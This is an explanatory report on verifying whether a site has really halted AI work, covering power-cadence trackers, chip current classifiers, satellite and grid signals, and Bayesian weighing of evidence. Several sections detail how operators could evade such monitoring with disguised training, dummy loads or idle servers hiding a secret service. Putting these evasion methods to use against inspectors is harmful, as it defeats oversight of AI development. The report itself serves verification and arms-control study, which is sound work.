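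The chips' own behaviour is at least as good an explanation. Zheng and colleagues found that chip utilisation fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. Utilisation usually measures how much of the time a chip is doing anything, so a chip handling one request can appear nearly as busy as one handling twenty. Lei and colleagues found that chips also draw extra power while they hold a model in memory. Some of the power may also have been used for work that the request data left out, because that data was a sample, while the power readings covered the whole cluster.

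On this platform, requests followed a strong daily cycle, but electricity use followed only a weak one. Data from one platform can't establish how common this is. Operators could flatten the electricity cycle further by saving batch jobs for quiet hours, but the published data don't show how large this effect is.

A site that does no inference can also show a daily rhythm. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a 10 MW site that ran only training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), with jobs arriving in the pattern recorded at a Chinese AI laboratory. Researchers submitted more jobs during the working day, so power rose during those hours. The table compares this site with their 1 MW inference site by dividing each site's highest power over a year by its average, at four levels of average use.

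| Share of servers in use, on average | Training and fine-tuning site | Inference site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.21 |

At 40% and above, the two sites are nearly identical on this measure. The daily pattern also faded at both sites as their load increased, because servers that are already busy can't respond to a rush of new work. An operator with expensive chips will want to keep them busy, so the daily pattern may be weakest at the sites that matter most.

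Weather also changes a data center's power use over the day. Suppose a site has a constant 100 MW of IT power, with a PUE of 1.15 at night and 1.25 on a hot afternoon. Its facility power would rise from 115 to 125 MW between night and afternoon without any change in computing. If the site instead ran an inference service whose IT power fell by 20 MW at night, cooling could account for about a third of the total daily change. Comparing weekdays with weekends of similar temperature would remove much of the effect of cooling, but a laboratory's scientific computing may also drop on weekends, so a weekend drop alone would not show that a site runs inference.

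The analyst would also need load figures for the site itself, because a nightly drop of 20 MW would be too small to detect in the region's total load.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

The most detailed work on recognising training from a site's total power is *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, which appeared in October 2026. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether an inspector with a meter on a site's supply could tell a large training run from inference. They had previously calculated how much hidden work a meter could miss when it measures only total energy, and in this paper they looked at the timing of changes in power.

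No recordings from a real data center were available, so the study generated artificial ones. Its model of training came from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which based the model on published measurements. Each simulated run repeats a cycle of calculation and data exchange 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Calculation takes 55 to 80% of each cycle, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

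In a real run, the cadence drifts. Every iteration waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues added this drift to the model. Drift makes the rhythm harder to detect with a simple test, which looks for a lot of variation at one fixed frequency. If the cadence moves from 0.9 to 1.1 cycles a second during the recording, the variation is spread over a range of frequencies and no single one stands out.

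Their method follows the cadence as it moves. It works on five-minute recordings in four steps:

1. Software cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames, each 16 seconds long.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
3. It compares each frequency with the middle value for that frame. The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio, so a frequency of middling strength scores zero.
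4. It searches for the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that collects the most contrast. Each move to a neighbouring frequency costs one point.

The final score is

Score = (total contrast along the path − number of moves) ÷ number of frames

For example, if the cadence is 20 times as strong as the middle value in every frame, the contrast is ln 20, or about 3.0. If the path moves 12 times as it follows the cadence, the score is (36 × 3.0 − 12) ÷ 36, or about 2.7. A recording of inference also has a best path, but it can only link random peaks, and each jump between distant peaks subtracts a lot from the score. One simulated inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

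This technique, called a Viterbi tracker, came from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, where engineers and physicists also look for a faint, drifting tone. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would cause a false alarm. They then tested 200 simulated recordings with a large run at each of several amounts of drift. The tracker detected all of the runs when the drift was small or moderate and 96% when it was most extreme. A test at a fixed frequency detected 98% with no drift, 59% with small drift, and 23% with moderate drift.

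At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a site with no large training run would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a way to combine all of a day's scores into one decision. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method raised three false alarms.

### How fast the meter has to be

The tracker needs at least two readings a second. In the simulations, detection stayed close to 100% when the meter took 20, 10, 5 or 2 readings a second. It fell to 33% at one reading a second and was no better than chance at one every two seconds.

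When a meter takes readings too slowly, a fast rhythm can look like a slow one. Suppose power rises and falls 0.9 times a second and the meter takes one reading a second. Each reading comes a tenth of a cycle earlier in the rhythm than the last, so the readings seem to trace a wave that repeats every ten seconds. A wave that slow is outside the range the tracker searches. In the simulation, two readings a second are just enough. A meter that filters out fast changes before taking its readings, as many do, would need about 3.4 a second to cover the whole range.

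A fast meter can still fail if each reading is an average over too long a period. The share of a swing that survives averaging is

Surviving share = |sin(π × f × τ) ÷ (π × f × τ)|

where f is the number of cycles a second and τ is the averaging period in seconds. With one cycle a second, 90% of the swing survives averaging over a quarter of a second, and 64% survives half a second. Nothing survives a full second, because each reading then covers exactly one high phase and one low phase. The simulated detection rates reflect this. The tracker still caught 94% of training runs with half-second averages but only 32% with one-second averages, even at 20 readings a second.

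An ordinary utility record, with one average reading every 15 minutes, is too coarse to show the cadence of training iterations. If a site's power swung by 30 MW about once a second, a 15-minute average would retain at most 0.035% of the swing, or roughly 10 kW. Each reading would also cover about 900 iterations, so no software could recover the cadence.

### What a detection would mean

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might disguise a training run. The tracker caught at least 95% of the recordings in 43 of the 46 settings they tried. The most effective disguise hid 73% of five-minute recordings, but when the inspector watched for a whole day, the combined test caught 87% of the runs that used it. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result, and a less effective one required 267% more. The model had only 30 million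 parameters, so the extra computing needed for a leading model could be quite different.

These results are promising for a passive meter, but they all depend on simulated power. Measurements give some support to the training half of the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half from what is known about how AI services schedule work, and did not check it against recordings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the tracker will raise more false alarms. Equipment between the chips and the meter, especially batteries installed to smooth the site's demand, could also weaken the cadence.

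The tracker could also miss training whose rhythm falls outside the range of frequencies it searched. Patel and colleagues described the power of working training clusters as swinging "every few seconds". A four-second iteration repeats 0.25 times a second, just below that range. Kimpson and colleagues point out that an inspector could search for slower rhythms by using longer frames, but they did not measure how well that would work. Some newer training methods also let chips run without waiting for one another, so there may be no common rhythm to find.

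A correct detection means only that the site's power use has a persistent, slowly drifting rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues list other possible causes, including scientific programs with a similar cycle and large batches of inference. They also found a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second on a single A100 chip, caused by the chip's own power controls. An operator who really had replaced AI training with weather forecasting could therefore still set off the alarm.

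A more basic problem with using the tracker to verify a complete halt is that the researchers designed it to find undeclared training at a site that is allowed to run inference. They set its threshold on recordings full of inference, so that inference would not trigger it. A site that had promised to stop all AI work could therefore serve customers at full capacity without triggering the tracker, even if the tracker worked perfectly. The same recordings also contained a few small training and fine-tuning runs, which together used a tenth of the peak AI power.

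The tracker would be more useful for a partial halt that banned large training runs and allowed everything else. An alarm would then be a good reason to ask the operator for an explanation. Several days without an alarm would be evidence against an ordinary large training run, assuming the meter measured all the site's power.

### Identifying the work of a single chip

Inference is easier to recognise close to the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around an Nvidia H200's power cable and recorded the current 10 million times a second.

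The researchers made 930 five-second recordings. Of these, 680 covered 17 language models, with 10 recordings of inference and 10 of each of three kinds of training for each model. The other 250 covered 25 non-AI conditions, including an idle chip. Software first decided whether a recording showed AI work and, if it did, whether that work was training or inference.

The classifier labeled 97% of the recordings correctly, even though every test used AI models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because it includes a step that inference lacks, in which the chip updates the model's parameters. That step depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the current briefly becomes quieter.

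Checking a halt requires telling inference apart from both training and non-AI computing, and this is the only result here that does so. The probe responds only to changes of 34 cycles a second or faster, while the tracker uses only those of 1.7 or slower. Cutting the number of readings by a factor of 256 barely affected the accuracy but still left about 39,000 a second, nearly 20,000 times as many as the tracker needs.

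An accuracy of 97% could still produce many wrong labels at a large site. If it applied equally to genuine non-AI work, one five-second recording from each of 1,000 chips would produce about 30 wrong labels. Longer recordings should help if the errors are random, but not if the software consistently mislabels a particular program. The dataset has only 25 non-AI conditions, so an operator could easily be running a program it doesn't include.

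Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69%. They tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises and 48 to 88% for the fourth, which an extra rule raised to at least 98%. They did not test disguised inference, which would be a greater concern at a site that claims to run only scientific programs.

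Chips can also report their own power and activity. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a study in which Rahman and Tajdari reliably detected training from such reports at one reading a second, a rate at which the facility tracker fails. Each report covers one chip and includes temperature and data transfer as well as power. But the operator's software delivers the reports, so a dishonest operator could replace them with reports from an innocent job.

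### Checking for anything undeclared

The labels can be wrong on new recordings. In the follow-up *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 and ran it through two versions of the software that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One version labelled every recording of ordinary prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed a hidden training run. Both versions had worked well on the original recordings, so an inspector would have had no warning of either failure.

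Kimpson proposed a simpler test in which the operator declares what the chip will run and the inspector records the current while the chip runs it. Software trained only on those recordings raises an alarm when the current looks different, so it needs no examples of forbidden work.

In his test, the declared work was inference and idling. He hid 188 scored episodes of training among the inference, some only about five seconds long, and the check detected all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared, and the check was also in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs.

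This is useful for verifying a complete halt, because if the operator declares a chip idle, it doesn't matter whether an alarm comes from training, inference or a physics simulation. Kimpson did not test a check that had learned only from recordings of an idle chip. But when he left prompt reading out of the recordings the check learned from, it flagged all prompt reading, which suggests that it would also flag inference on a supposedly idle chip.

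The check is harder to use where the operator switches to other computing, because the inspector would need recordings of every permitted program. The recordings would also have to come from several days, since a check based on a few minutes from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. The inspector also has to be sure that the recordings contain only what the operator declared. If training is running while they are made, the check can end up treating training as permitted and fail to flag it later.

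Kimpson used one chip and one small model. Nobody has shown that the method works for thousands of chips, or with one probe shared among several chips. The method also requires inspectors to enter the building and attach equipment, which the rival government in this case cannot do.

### From the chip to the satellite

The detail in the power draw that identifies inference disappears in stages between the chip and an outside observer. Components inside the server store a little energy, which smooths the fastest changes. In the rack, variations in the power draw of many chips overlap and partly cancel. Mughees and colleagues note that rack equipment, backup power systems and batteries can weaken the fluctuations further before they reach the grid connection.

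| Place of measurement | Readings | What they could show about the kind of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Power cable of one chip | Tens of thousands a second or more | Training, inference or non-AI work |
| Server or rack | Ten to a few hundred a second | Training swings; sometimes a known program |
| Whole site's supply | At least two a second | The cadence of a large training run |
| Utility meter or regional load | One every 15 minutes or hour | At best, a daily or weekly rhythm |
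| Satellite | A few a day or fewer | Nothing specific |

Someone outside the fence may be able to take the measurement in the third row. In principle, a magnetic sensor like the one Staats patented could measure the current in a power line several times a second, which is fast enough for the tracker. Nobody has published such a test, and the sensor would miss any power the site generated itself.

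Mughees and colleagues report that Dominion Energy traced a rapid oscillation in electricity demand to a single data center campus in northern Virginia. Over several months, the utility's grid sensors had recorded the load on several substations oscillating about 14.7 times a second. A sensor needs to take about 30 readings a second to capture an oscillation that fast, so some utilities have faster instruments than the tracker requires. But 14.7 cycles a second is about ten times faster than the quickest cadence in the simulated training runs, and an oscillation can come from power equipment as well as from computing.

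No satellite could detect a training run's repeated power dips as heat, even if it filmed the site continuously. Suppose a training run at a 100 MW site lowers power by 30 MW for 0.35 seconds in every iteration. Each dip reduces the heat released by about 10 million joules. If the cooling system holds 500 tonnes of water, that would change the water's temperature by about 0.005°C, so the cooling yard would look the same as it would under a constant load with the same average power.

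Inference draws power for thousands of unrelated requests at once, and their combined load has no feature known to be unique to inference. Random variation could come from a chatbot or a queue of drug-screening jobs, a flat load could come from batch inference or a bitcoin mine, and a daily rhythm could come from customers, researchers or the weather. A faster meter outside the site would measure the combined load more accurately but would not remove this ambiguity.

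No published method can identify inference remotely. If a site's power draw doesn't show the repeating pattern of training iterations, that is some evidence against a large training run but almost none against an AI service. If the operator says that a busy site now does only scientific work, outsiders can't confirm it from the site's heat or electricity use. To confirm that AI work had stopped, they would need access to the chips, or the operator would have to turn the servers off.

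## Electrical load kept up to mislead observers

An owner who wants to hide what a site is doing can keep its electricity use up with a dummy load of heaters or meaningless computation. This looks the same as real work on a power meter or in a thermal image. Keeping 100 MW running for a month costs a few million dollars, which most governments could easily afford. But finding a dummy load would not prove that anyone was lying, because honest AI companies also run meaningless computation to protect the grid.

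### What the owner wants believed

A government that has stopped its AI work may want a rival to think it hasn't. During talks on a mutual halt, a site that looks busy is something to give up in return for a concession. It might also deter a rival that hopes to pull ahead. To keep heat, steam and grid load near normal, the government would have to go on paying for the electricity:

100 MW × 24 hours × 30 days = 72,000 MWh

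Keeping up the load for a month would take about 72,000 MWh of electricity, which would cost $4.3 million at an assumed price of $60 per MWh, $2.9 million at $40, or $7.2 million at $100. A site of this size might hold 40,000 chips. If each cost $30,000, also an assumption, the chips would be worth $1.2 billion, and the electricity at $60 per MWh would cost less than half a percent of that. The government could avoid wasting the electricity by running weather forecasts, which would keep the cooling yard just as warm.

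A government that has promised a complete halt may instead want its rival to believe that all the machines are idle while some still run a model for its own agencies. It needs no dummy load, because the idle servers draw enough power to hide the busy ones. In the earlier example of a site with 100 MW of IT power, the whole site draws 15 MW if an eighth of the servers are busy and the rest are off, but 41 to 51 MW if the rest are idle. Hiding the busy servers this way therefore takes an extra 26 to 36 MW.

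The government could also keep its AI running at full scale and claim that the site now does ordinary scientific computing. This would add nothing to the electricity bill, but the government would need to show results from the declared work, such as forecasts that other people can use.

| What outsiders are to believe | What is really happening | Extra electricity cost over 30 days, at $60 per MWh | Effect on the signals |
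|---|---|---|---|
| AI is still running | AI has stopped, and a 100 MW dummy load is running | $4.3 million | Heat, steam and grid load stay near normal |
| The machines are idle | An eighth of the servers run AI | $1.1–1.6 million | Heat and grid load look like those of an idle site |
| The machines do ordinary computing | AI runs at full scale | None | Heat and grid load stay normal; only rapid changes in power might differ |

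The price of electricity offers little protection against a broken promise to halt, because the two deceptions that break such a promise cost less than the bluff that doesn't.

### Meaningless computation in honest data centers

Large training runs can make a site's power draw swing by tens or even hundreds of megawatts, about once a second. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements of a large training job in which most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. The paper explains that this worries utilities because long power lines and turbine shafts have natural frequencies close to that range, so a swing at the wrong rate can build up and damage equipment. In January 2019 an unstable generating unit in Florida set off such an oscillation, with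 swings of only about 200 MW, and it continued until the unit went out of service.

Utilities may therefore limit how quickly a customer's load can change and how far it can swing. Operators can comply by giving the chips other work whenever training pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that monitors each chip and starts pointless matrix multiplications when its activity drops. Firefly could hold a chip at its full rated power and slowed the real training by less than 5%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software that the company uses in its own data centers. The software sends each chip a stream of tiny tasks, treats a quick reply as a sign that the chip is idle, and reacts within about five milliseconds.

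Keeping electrical load up with dummy work is at least as old as the current generation of large clusters. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* reports that engineers added a dummy-workload option called "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup" to PyTorch, a widely used program for training models.

Nvidia has since built the function into its hardware. On its GB200 systems, an operator can set a power floor of up to 90% of a chip's rated maximum. The operator also chooses how long the chip stays at that floor after its work stops, and how fast its power then falls. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a 90% floor on their recorded training job, energy use rose by 10.5%. For a job that would otherwise use 72,000 MWh in a month, the increase is about 7,600 MWh, all used for meaningless work, or $450,000 at the assumed price. So an honest company might spend about a tenth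 as much on smoothing its load as a government would spend on the whole bluff.

Chips can briefly exceed their rated maximum power by 10%, so even with a 90% floor their power can vary by 20% of that maximum. If a utility allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the operator also needs filler software or energy storage.

Storage wastes much less energy. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with capacitors that charge when chips need less power and discharge when they need more. In a test, they cut peak demand on the grid by 30%. Each chip has 65 joules of storage, which could absorb a 500 W drop for only 0.13 seconds. For longer pauses, the GB300 has a "burner" that keeps the chip's power use constant while the chip waits for work. If no work comes, the burner gradually lowers the power.

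The newer Vera Rubin racks have about six times as much energy storage, according to NVIDIA, and keep power between a floor and a ceiling. Both racks hold 72 chips, so each Rubin chip has roughly 390 joules, enough to absorb the same 500 W drop for 0.78 seconds. This is longer than the 0.35-second pause in the earlier training example. A meter outside such a site could record nearly constant power while thousands of chips stopped and started together.

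Not all systems have these features. An engineering professor quoted by Utility Dive said Nvidia's new power supply works only with its high-end systems. Oracle says the built-in smoothing lasts one to two years, depending on use, while Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a chip's typical five years. Neither source is neutral, since Oracle was promoting its own software and Nvidia staff co-wrote the other estimate.

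### Test heaters and batteries

Engineers usually test a new hall's power supply and cooling before the servers arrive. They connect load banks, which are large electric heaters, and run them at the power the servers will use. A hall with 20 MW of heaters can have warm cooling units, spinning fans and loaded transformers even if it contains no chips. These tests normally last days or weeks, so an operator who still attributed a hall's heat to testing after six months would need to justify that claim.

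*The evolving role of energy storage systems* (Miller, Campbell and Sorensen, 2026) lists several ordinary uses for batteries at an AI site: bridging short outages, smoothing rapid fluctuations, limiting peak demand and getting a grid connection sooner. A battery that charges when the site's load is 90 MW and discharges when it is 110 MW can make a busy site look like a constant 100 MW load.

Operators may also lower their load to help the grid. NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* reports a test on May 3, 2025, in which a computing cluster in Phoenix cut its power use by 25% for three hours on a hot day, then returned to normal. An observer who saw only those three hours might have mistaken the cut for a partial halt.

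This equipment is not evidence of bad faith, since an operator will probably have installed it long before anyone announces a halt, and the utility may have required it. Whether the operator still has a reason to use it matters more. Smoothing is useful while training is running or winding down. NVIDIA says power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond when demand jumps, so an operator might reasonably take an hour or two to bring a large load down as well. A week after a real halt, there would be no training swings left to smooth, so smoothing would be a poor explanation for any remaining load. Outside observers couldn't tell that this load was filler, but they could ask what it was for.

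### The false fire at Rabta

In 1990, Libya used a fire to try to convince satellite observers that a chemical weapons plant had stopped operating. This is closer to a data center faking a halt than to one running a dummy load to look active.

The United States accused Libya of making poison gas at Rabta, southwest of Tripoli, and in December 1988 President Reagan said he was considering an attack. Libya insisted that the plant made medicine. On March 14, 1990, the plant caught fire, and a White House spokesman called it "out of business". According to Terrill's *Libya and the Quest for Chemical Weapons*, American officials at first expected the damage to stop work for at least a year.

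Evidence against the story emerged within weeks. The French company Spot Image photographed the site from its commercial satellite and said that the main buildings seemed untouched, according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990). The black marks were on what looked like storage buildings, about 800 yards (730 metres) from the main plant. In April, Spot Image's president said that the black areas were "mostly paint". Trucks had also reportedly brought in large numbers of old tyres, which burn with thick smoke. NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities* adds that convoys of trucks reportedly left the plant just before the fire and that its workers got an unexpected holiday. In June, the White House said that the fire was most likely a hoax.

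Satellite images exposed the fire as a fake because the smoke and scorch marks did not match the condition of the buildings, but the images did not show whether the plant was working. American officials said production had resumed by mid-May, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons*. Terrill thought Libya might have slowed or stopped production to make the fire more convincing. In the view of Arms Control Wonk (2007), Libya did close the plant that year and may have used the fire as an excuse for giving in to pressure.

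Inspectors later got access, but Libya's declaration to them does not resolve the disagreement. OPCW's *Libya Submits Initial Chemical Weapons Declaration* (2004) lists one inactivated production plant and about 23 tonnes of mustard gas. American analysts had estimated that Libya had made up to about 100 tonnes, according to a US presidential commission's *Case Study* of Libya. The lower figure suggests that Libya produced less than they feared, but it doesn't show when production ended. The commission also noted that chemical weapons plants have few features that identify them in images, which is also true of data centers.

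A dummy load would be harder to expose than the faked fire at Rabta because it really does use the electricity and release the heat, while paint can't reproduce the collapsed roof that a real fire would cause.

### A cold roof at Yongbyon

North Korea's Yongbyon reactor may be an example of the opposite trick, in which a working site looks cold. In Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon*, the analyst Bruce Songhak Chung reports that in a Landsat image from December 21, 2025, the reactor building was −5 to −6°C, colder than the river beside it, which was 0 to −1°C. But images from late January showed melted snow and ice along the riverbank, a sign that the reactor was still discharging warm water.

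North Korea had replaced the building's outer walls and roof a few months earlier. Chung suspects the work added insulation, but leaves open whether it was meant to save energy or mislead satellites. The insulation is also uncertain, because Landsat's wide pixels or a new roof with lower emissivity could also explain the reading.

Whatever the cause, the reactor's new roof was misleading, but the river was still a reliable sign of its heat because the roof didn't change where the cooling water went. A data center would also have to get rid of its heat. But CSIS cautions that thermal images cannot distinguish a reactor under maintenance from one making plutonium. Similarly, they can't distinguish a dummy load from AI workloads.

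### Clues that a load is not what it seems

38 North's *Checks and Balances* (2016) argues that combining different kinds of evidence helps guard against deceptions that could fool an analyst relying on satellite images alone. For a data center, an analyst could compare the site's power draw with what would be expected if it were doing the claimed work.

A faked load may be suspiciously constant. Real training runs crash, restart and pause to save copies of the model. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes power dropping steeply during these saves, then rising sharply again tens of seconds later. Cooling should also make a site's total load vary with the weather. If the load varied by 8% over a typical day before the announcement but by only 0.5% afterward, an analyst would have good reason to ask why.

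Many data centers draw steady power without any intent to mislead. The US Department of Energy describes the demand of regular data centers as relatively constant, and smoothing equipment can make an AI site's demand look much the same. A flat load is therefore little evidence of deception unless it differs from the site's own baseline.

The timing of changes in load offers another check. If a government wanted a rival to believe that a public AI service was still running, a load that stayed the same through nights, weekends and holidays would make the claim less convincing. It wouldn't disprove the claim, because a busy service can use nearly as much power at night as during the day. Conversely, a site that had supposedly switched from AI to weather forecasting would deserve a closer look if its load still rose and fell with its former customers' working hours.

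Network traffic is weak evidence of whether a data center is running AI workloads. Suppose a text service handles 300 million requests a day, and each request and its answer total 10 kilobytes. That is 3,000 gigabytes a day, or about 0.28 gigabits a second on average. A single fibre connection can carry hundreds of times as much, so a large AI service's traffic could easily go unnoticed in that of an ordinary data center. A fall in traffic at constant power would not prove that the load was fake either, because a training run can work for weeks on data already inside the building. Only a network operator or an intelligence agency is likely to have these traffic figures.

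Staffing and deliveries could help distinguish heaters from computers. Thousands of busy chips regularly need technicians and spare parts, while heaters need little attention. If a site kept drawing 100 MW while its car park emptied and deliveries stopped for a month, it would be more plausible that heaters were using the power. But chips doing meaningless calculations break down too, so normal staffing would not show that the work was useful.

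Even with all of these clues, an outside observer cannot tell some activities apart. Chips multiplying random numbers can draw the same power as chips processing a large batch of AI requests. An idle site can look the same as one running a small AI service among idle machines, and a training run with smoothed power draw can look the same as a steady scientific workload.

### Why switching off removes the problem

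All three deceptions depend on the owner being able to give a false explanation for the power the site draws. If the operator turns off the servers and disconnects their supply, there are no idle machines to hide busy ones among, no swings in power use from training to smooth out, and no declared computing to imitate. If an observer saw the site in the earlier example drawing 20 MW instead of about 2 MW, they wouldn't need to work out whether the power was going to AI, idle servers or heaters, because a site that was supposed to be off shouldn't be powering any of them.

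Switching off a site that would otherwise idle at 30 to 41 MW also saves about $1.2 to 1.7 million a month at the assumed electricity price. The drawbacks are a slower restart and, at a shared site, having to move other customers' work elsewhere. Observers still have to account for on-site generation.

Two states that agreed to switch off their sites could also agree to postpone heater tests in new halls, or to announce them in advance with start and end dates and an expected load. If one state announced a ten-day test at 20 MW, a 20 MW load on the eleventh day would be a clear reason to ask for an inspection.

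## Judging a claimed halt from the combined evidence

No single signal can show whether a halt is real, so an analyst has to combine several uncertain ones. One way is to assign a probability to each of the five states (off, idle, running a reduced AI service, running AI at full scale, and running other computing) and update the probabilities as evidence comes in. In the hypothetical case below, a month of good observations shows that a site's power use has fallen by about four fifths, but this barely changes the probability that the halt is real. Seeing open switches on the power lines would change it a great deal.

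### Thirty days at an invented site

A hypothetical site normally draws 300 MW. It has six equal halls and 120 cooling-tower units, each with one large fan. It has diesel backup generators but no gas plant, and load in its grid zone averages 5,000 MW. A rival's analysts have four months of baseline data. At noon on February 1, the site's government announces that all AI work there has stopped, without saying what the machines will do instead.

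| Date | Signal | Observation | Baseline in similar weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 3 | Optical image, −4°C | Thin steam over all six halls | Thick steam in nine of ten images |
| February 8 | Thermal image, 4 a.m. | 19 cooling units warm, three or four at each hall | 100 units warm |
| February 10–16 | None | Cloud | – |
| February 19 | Optical image, 8°C | No steam; coloured fringes on a few fans | Steam rare; fringes on most fans |
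| February 24 | Thermal image, 4 a.m. | 17 cooling units warm, two or three at each hall; generators cold | 100 units warm; generators cold |
| March 2 | Grid load over 30 days | 210 MW below the forecast, on average | Close to the forecast |

The grid data imply a site load of 300 − 210 = 90 MW, but with a large error. A typical daily forecast error of 3% would be 150 MW in this zone. If 30 days again count as only ten independent ones, the comparison with the baseline month has an error of about 67 MW.

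The thermal images give a second estimate. The number of warm units fell from 100 to an average of 18. If each warm unit removes as much heat as before, the site is giving off 18% of its normal heat, or 54 MW. Each unit may now be removing more or less heat, so the analysts allow an error of 30 MW.

To combine the two estimates, the analysts give more weight to the one with the smaller error:

Combined estimate = (90 ÷ 67² + 54 ÷ 30²) ÷ (1 ÷ 67² + 1 ÷ 30²) ≈ 60 MW

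Error of the combined estimate = 1 ÷ √(1 ÷ 67² + 1 ÷ 30²) ≈ 27 MW

The site is therefore drawing roughly a fifth of its normal power. This estimate relies mainly on only two thermal images, and the operator could have known when the satellite would pass. The grid data cover every hour of the month, so the site is unlikely to have run at full load between the images.

### Fans, steam and warm metal count once

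The log also records steam and fan movement. Like warm metal, these are signs of the same heat leaving through the same equipment. Anything that hides one of these signs may hide the others, so they are not independent evidence.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a site at full load is getting rid of its heat by some route the analysts don't know about, such as a pipe to a river. All three signs would then be missing. If there is no such route, each sign still has a 10% chance of being missing because of weather or a poor image. The chance that any one sign is missing at full load is

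0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

If a site that is off never shows the sign, its absence is 1 ÷ 0.19, or about 5.3, times as likely when the site is off as when it is at full load. An analyst who multiplied the three signs together as if they were independent would get 5.3 × 5.3 × 5.3, or about 150. The correct chance that all three are missing at full load is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.101

so the three together are worth a factor of only about 10. A fourth or fifth sign of heat would hardly raise it, because the unknown route would hide those too.

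Grid load should count as separate evidence from heat because the two have different weaknesses. A hidden pipe could carry heat away from a site without reducing the electricity it buys. An on-site turbine could reduce those purchases, but the site would still give off as much heat. The analysts therefore combined one estimate from heat with one from the grid.

### From megawatts to five probabilities

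Next, the analysts have to judge how likely each state is to produce a given power estimate. The percentages in this table are assumptions, and each column adds up to 100.

| Estimated power | Off | Idle | Reduced AI service | AI at full scale | Other computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 MW | 80 | 10 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 30–120 MW | 18 | 85 | 75 | 1 | 1 |
| 120–240 MW | 1 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
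| Over 240 MW | 1 | 1 | 2 | 95 | 95 |

The 80 in the first column comes from the measurement error. A site that is off still uses about 5 MW for lights, pumps and security, so with an error of 27 MW, the estimate would be under 30 MW about four times in five. The reduced AI service column is close to the idle column because an operator who has promised a complete halt has a strong reason to keep any secret service small enough to look like idle machines. The last two columns are identical because machines kept equally busy draw about the same power whatever they compute. The small entries allow for mistakes and deception, such as heaters running in a site whose servers are off.

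The analysts then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability:

New probability of a state = old probability × likelihood ÷ sum of the same product over all five states

Suppose they start with 20% for each state. The February estimate of 60 MW falls in the second row, so the probability that the site is idle becomes

(20 × 85) ÷ (20 × (18 + 85 + 75 + 1 + 1)) = 85 ÷ 180 ≈ 47%

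The next table shows the February result and three other outcomes the same site might have produced. The bottom row is the total for off, idle and other computing, the three states in which the halt is real.

| State | Start | Over 240 MW | 30–120 MW (February) | Under 30 MW | Under 30 MW, switches open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 20% | Under 1% | 10% | 75% | 99% |
| Idle | 20% | Under 1% | 47% | 9% | Under 1% |
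| Reduced AI service | 20% | 1% | 42% | 14% | Under 1% |
| AI at full scale | 20% | 49% | Under 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Other computing | 20% | 49% | Under 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| **The halt is real** | **60%** | **50%** | **58%** | **85%** | **99%** |

The analysts learned a lot in February about the site's electricity and almost nothing about whether its government was telling the truth. Full-scale AI is practically ruled out. But the chance that the halt is real went from 60% to 58%, because idle machines and a small AI service explain 60 MW about equally well. Another month at 60 MW would give them a better estimate of the power without separating the two. (The tiny share for other computing depends on the assumption that an operator would fill the machines with other work. A site running a little weather forecasting would also fit 60 MW.)

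A load near 300 MW would not have changed the analysts' equal starting odds between AI at full scale and other computing. Starting odds of two to one would also have stayed the same.

The last column adds the state of the site's switches and generators. Suppose the estimate is under 30 MW, the switches on all the main lines are open and the generators are cold, with only a minor line still supplying the lights. The analysts might expect to see this at half of all sites that are off, since an operator can turn off servers without touching the substation. They might expect it at 1% of idle or busy sites, where the machines would need a hidden supply, and at 2% of sites running a reduced AI service, which might be small enough to run on the minor line. Off then scores 80 × 0.5 = 40, a reduced service scores 15 × 0.02 = 0.3, and the other three score even less.

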